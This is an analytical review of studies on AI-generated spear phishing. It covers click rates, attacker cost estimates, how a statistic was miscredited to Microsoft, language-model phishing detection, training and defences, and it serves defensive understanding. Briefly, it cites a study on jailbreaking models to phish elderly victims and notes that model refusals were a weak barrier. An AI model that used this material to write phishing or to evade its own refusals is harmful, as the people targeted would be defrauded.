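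Heiding and colleagues also write that AI is more profitable than experts for groups of around 5,000 people, regardless of what share of clicks leads to payment. With a wage of $2.25, however, their inputs make AI more profitable only above about 15,500 people. The 5,000 figure seems to be left over from the preprint, which used the average Russian wage of $5.47. An expert's time costs more at that wage, so the savings from using AI cover the cost of building it at about 6,200 people.

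All these estimates depend on the click-through rate staying at 54 percent for thousands of strangers. The team sent emails to 101 volunteers at universities, most of whom probably had public profiles and all of whom expected messages. It did not test the tool at scale, where some targets would have little information online and email providers might notice the campaign.

### The earlier cost estimates

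In their IEEE Access paper on the 2023 experiment, Heiding and colleagues had made a simpler estimate of how much each successful click must bring in to pay for the attacker's time. For 112 recipients and the same US wage, they got $4.60 for spear phishing by hand, $1.52 for GPT-4 with the V-Triad, 41 cents for generic phishing and 9 cents for GPT-4 alone. They used the time participants spent on the sign-up form as a stand-in for the time an attacker would spend on research. They also forecast 12 cents for a future AI that gathered the information itself.

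The 2024 tool was the AI the team had forecast. With the inputs from the 2026 paper, the same calculation gives about $1.16 per click, nearly ten times the forecast. The figure is higher mainly because the team had predicted a total of 15 minutes of work for all 112 people but later assumed one minute per person.

The estimated cost of generic phishing changes even more, from 41 cents a click to about $75, because the team first divided 15 minutes of work among all the recipients and later counted 15 minutes for each one. The earlier method is more realistic, and it makes generic phishing much more competitive with AI than it appears in the 2026 estimates.

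## Do other studies agree, and which defences work?

Other studies agree that personalised AI emails get more clicks than generic ones, but the largest of them found that a person still did much better than AI. Language models can catch many phishing emails, but none of these studies has shown that they can do so without flagging too much legitimate mail. The safest plan is to assume that some people will click and to limit the damage a click can do.

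### The largest field test

Czybik and colleagues tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. They searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 people. For 3,310 of these, language models wrote a short profile and then a personalised email. A senior researcher did the same by hand for another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, a password message written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

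| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The paper gives 10.0 percent for the personal AI emails because it divides by emails sent in that row and by emails delivered in the others.)

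The paper's headline result is that personalisation almost tripled the click-through rate. A summary from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures probably overstate the effect, because most people who got a generic email had no public information online, and these people clicked less. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Their published click rates average about 7 percent for the AI-written version and 5 percent for the human-written one. Against this fairer comparison, personalised AI emails got a little under twice as many clicks, which is still more than chance would explain.

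The 2024 experiment did not test human emails written for individual targets, because its experts wrote one email for their whole group. Here a person researched each target and wrote to them individually, and these emails beat AI's by about 14 points. With 99 recipients, the true rate for the human emails could be anywhere from 17 to 34 percent, but even 17 percent is well above AI's rate. One researcher wrote all the human emails, so the result depends partly on that person's skill.

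The human lead also depends on the models, which were small and ran on the team's own hardware. Czybik and colleagues chose them for privacy, and because a careful attacker might avoid commercial services that keep records. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. The best commercial models are now far more capable than anything in the study, so humans may not keep their lead if the study is repeated with those models.

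The researchers were surprised that people with the most public information clicked on only 6.3 percent of the personal AI emails, compared with more than 12 percent for people with less. Similar people who got generic emails clicked on 5.6 and 5.3 percent, so personalisation hardly helped with this group. The researchers think the models paraphrased long profiles until the emails became vague, which would fit the finding by Francia and colleagues that vague details raise suspicion. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The typical email reused 17 percent of a long profile's words and 18 percent of a shorter one's, and a longer profile would lower that share anyway. Most of the emails were academic invitations and similar messages, which well-known academics may get more often and trust less.

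Two other large studies tested AI emails that were not personalised. Weinz and colleagues (2025) covered 36,699 people in three organisations, and Bethany and colleagues covered 9,129 at a university. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, the AI emails in the Weinz study got click-through rates above 30 percent, particularly in smaller companies, and sometimes did better than traditional phishing. In the Bethany study, AI matched human writers at imitating messages from inside the organisation. These results agree with the near-tie between the two generic emails at TU Braunschweig, so it doesn't seem to matter much whether a person or an AI writes bulk phishing emails.

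### Why the rates can't be ranked

AI phishing got 54 percent in 2024 and 10 percent in the later study, but the recipients were in very different situations, so the difference doesn't mean that AI phishing became less effective.

| Experiment | Recipients | What they expected | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 volunteers | Marketing emails and a gift card | 30% | 69% |
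| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 volunteers | Marketing emails and a small reward | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 employees | Phishing tests in the coming weeks | 10% | 24% |

A week before the first emails, the employees had received training material with instructions to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier study by Baillon and colleagues in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them. The volunteers in the other two experiments had no such warning.

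Studies also differ in how many chances they give people to click. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers from two groups in California. Someone who gets three emails has more chances to click than someone who gets one, so a rate per person isn't comparable with a rate per email.

Some studies don't measure clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers asked one group how suspicious three AI-written phishing emails seemed and another group the same about three real ones, with two harmless messages mixed into each set. They chose this method partly because sending personalized phishing emails to real targets raises ethical problems. The answers can show which set looks more convincing to someone who is paying attention, but they can't predict what the same person would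 do with a full inbox.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, because both groups face the same conditions. Human-written emails got about 2.3 times as many clicks as AI-written ones in the 2023 study and at TU Braunschweig, and the same number in the 2024 study. AI did best where a strong commercial model had a profile of each recipient and the experts had only one general email, which helps explain why the results differ.

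### How "54 percent against 12" became industry data

Articles about AI phishing often report that AI emails have a 54 percent click-through rate, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. These figures come from two groups of 26 volunteers in the 2024 experiment. Many readers will have seen them attributed to Microsoft.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gives both click-through rates without a source note or any mention of an experiment or sample size. Two sentences later, it does cite the Harvard preprint on the experiment, but for a different claim, that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The report also says that Microsoft screens 5 billion emails a day, so a reader could easily assume that the rates come from those emails.

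Microsoft's infographic *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), which is based on the report, is more misleading. It repeats the two rates without a source, and its endnote attributes all data to Microsoft's own incident response team unless otherwise stated.

Others then credited Microsoft with the measurement. The email security company Paubox's article *Microsoft* states that the report "measured" the 54 percent, and describes the 12 percent as the rate for emails written manually. That description is wrong, since the experts also wrote their emails manually and got 54 percent. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* also presents the rates as Microsoft's, citing another news site, The Register.

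The experiment shows that well-made emails get more clicks than an adapted spam message, whether AI or human experts write them. Leaving out the experts makes AI seem to be the cause of the whole gap. The "4.5 times" that usually accompanies the figure also rests on only three people clicking on the control email. Two more clicks would have reduced the multiple to 2.8.

### AI phishing in real attacks

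Attackers do use AI for phishing, but there is no good measurement of how often. Microsoft has better data on phishing in general. In its investigations between July 2024 and June 2025, 28 percent of breaches began with phishing or other social engineering, 18 percent with unpatched web systems and 12 percent with exposed remote services. Cedarbaum cites a much higher estimate of at least 90 percent, but the two figures may not count the same thing, since phishing can play a part in a breach without starting it.

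In a second set of Microsoft data, from its threat-hunting service, attackers got in through phishing 35 percent of the time and through ClickFix 47 percent of the time. In ClickFix attacks, a fake error or support message persuades people to run a harmful command themselves. Neither data set separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Microsoft also says it stopped $4 billion of attempted fraud in a year and describes many of the attempts as "likely aided by AI content", so AI's role in them is a guess.

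*SoK*, a survey of 44 studies by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), repeats an estimate by the security training company KnowBe4 that 82 percent of phishing emails involve language models. It is hard to see how anyone could know this, because an email doesn't record who wrote it and outsiders have to infer AI use from the style. A criminal who only used AI to correct the grammar may also be counted the same as one who automated everything. The survey also links ChatGPT's release to a 4,151 percent increase in phishing, but the timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it.

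Chen and colleagues do point to firmer evidence. Security companies and intelligence agencies have disclosed cases in which organised groups used language models to write more deceptive phishing emails. These cases show that the practice exists, but not what share of phishing it accounts for.

### Can language models catch phishing?

The researchers who ran the 2023 experiment also asked several language models to examine phishing emails. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Claude recognised 25 percent of GPT-4's emails as phishing when asked what their purpose was, and 100 percent when asked whether they were suspicious. If the test used the four GPT-4 emails printed in the paper, those figures represent one email and four. Asking whether an email is suspicious can affect the answer, which is much the same reason Vishwanath tests people in their own inboxes.

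Heiding and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with five models and 20 emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 correctly when asked about suspicion. The researchers write in their introduction that asking about suspicion did not increase false positives (legitimate emails wrongly flagged), but they later report a great many from Mistral's model.

The researchers then had Claude and GPT-4o rate how suspicious each email was in a larger set of 381. They counted a rating above 50 percent as a detection.

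| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI emails sent to participants | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI emails to invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |

Claude caught 97.25 percent of the 363 phishing emails. GPT-4o did badly on the AI-written ones. On average, it gave legitimate emails a suspicion score of 22 and phishing emails written by Claude only 24. A company that buys "AI detection" therefore needs to know which model it is getting and how well that model detects phishing.

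Claude's score is less general than it looks, because 301 of the 363 emails came from the same set of instructions. The test therefore mostly measured how well Claude recognised the output of one tool. All ten of its misses were ordinary phishing emails, the kind the researchers expected it to find most easily. The models could also see the sender's address, and Claude often gave the sender as its reason for suspicion. An attacker who took over a colleague's real account would remove that clue.

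The bigger problem is the legitimate mail. Eighteen emails are far too few to measure false positives, because a filter that wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate mail would still get all 18 right about 40 percent of the time. And 5 percent would be a serious failure. Suppose that 1 percent of a company's mail is phishing:

- Out of 1,000 emails, 10 are phishing, and the filter catches nearly all of them.
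- The other 990 are legitimate, and the filter flags 5 percent of them, or about 50.
- Staff therefore see about 60 warnings, of which 50 are wrong.

People who see five false warnings for every true one will probably start to ignore them. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, half the warnings would be right. To show with reasonable confidence that a filter's rate is below 1 percent, researchers would have to test it on about 300 legitimate emails and get no false positives. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their unbalanced set limits what they can claim about general email filtering.

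Cost is less of an obstacle. The researchers estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3 to $9, and they think most models would already prevent losses greater than their running costs.

When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter on their phishing emails, it flagged one out of 3,949. For the experiment itself, they had the filter let every email through. They note that a filter could have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names once someone noticed the pattern. This would protect later recipients more than the first ones, and an attacker could change the names.

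Another approach is to detect AI writing instead of phishing. Heiding and colleagues cite Opara and colleagues (2025), whose method based on writing style was 96 percent accurate. But as more people use AI for ordinary email, AI writing becomes a weaker sign of phishing. Refusals by the models are also a weak barrier, as the 2024 experiment showed.

### Does training help?

The evidence on training is mixed. Czybik and colleagues cite three studies in which it worked and three in which it had limited effect. Results at their own university hint that it may help against familiar attacks. Two training exercises there in 2024 had click-through rates of 5.3 and 7.0 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for a similar generic email in the new study. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and the researchers say holidays or inactive accounts could also explain the drop.

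Heiding and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect training to offer too little protection, especially against AI. They list familiar complaints about training, including bored participants, irrelevant or outdated material and lessons people soon forget. Much of this is consistent with Vishwanath's case for diagnosing users first.

However, weak results from ordinary training don't show that his alternative works. To test it, a company would have to randomly assign some staff to training based on a diagnosis of their beliefs and habits, give the rest the standard course, and compare how often each group clicked on phishing links months later. None of these studies did this. Heiding and colleagues suggest that language models could tailor training to each user, which would make Vishwanath's approach cheaper, but that also needs testing.

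Training should at least stop presenting urgency and bad grammar as the main warning signs. In a survey after the TU Braunschweig test, people who had received personal AI emails reported feeling little pressure to click. This evidence is weak because only 19 people completed the survey, but it fits the V-Triad's emphasis on not arousing suspicion.

### Limiting the damage

A click is usually only the first step in an attack, and the experiments stopped there. Czybik and colleagues think the most reliable protection is technical limits on what can happen after a click. They recommend giving each account only the access it needs, separating parts of the network, opening risky files in isolation and requiring a second proof of identity besides a password (multi-factor authentication).

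Microsoft says multi-factor authentication blocks more than 99 percent of unauthorised access attempts. Microsoft sells such systems, and the figure presumably includes many automated attempts to guess passwords, so it doesn't show how well multi-factor authentication stops a skilled phisher. Some attacks don't need the password. In device code phishing, the attacker sends the victim a code, and the victim gives the attacker access to the account by entering it on a genuine login page. Microsoft saw 93 percent of that year's cases in the second half, so the technique was spreading quickly.

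Czybik and colleagues also advise organisations to publish fewer personal details. Their results only partly support this, since the people with the most public information were the hardest for AI to fool. Removing an address or profile altogether would make a personalised attack more difficult, but universities and public bodies often can't do that.

The most useful habit for an individual is to check an unexpected request through another channel, such as a phone number they already have. This works even when the email contains no visible mistake. The language models in the 2024 detection test often gave the same advice.
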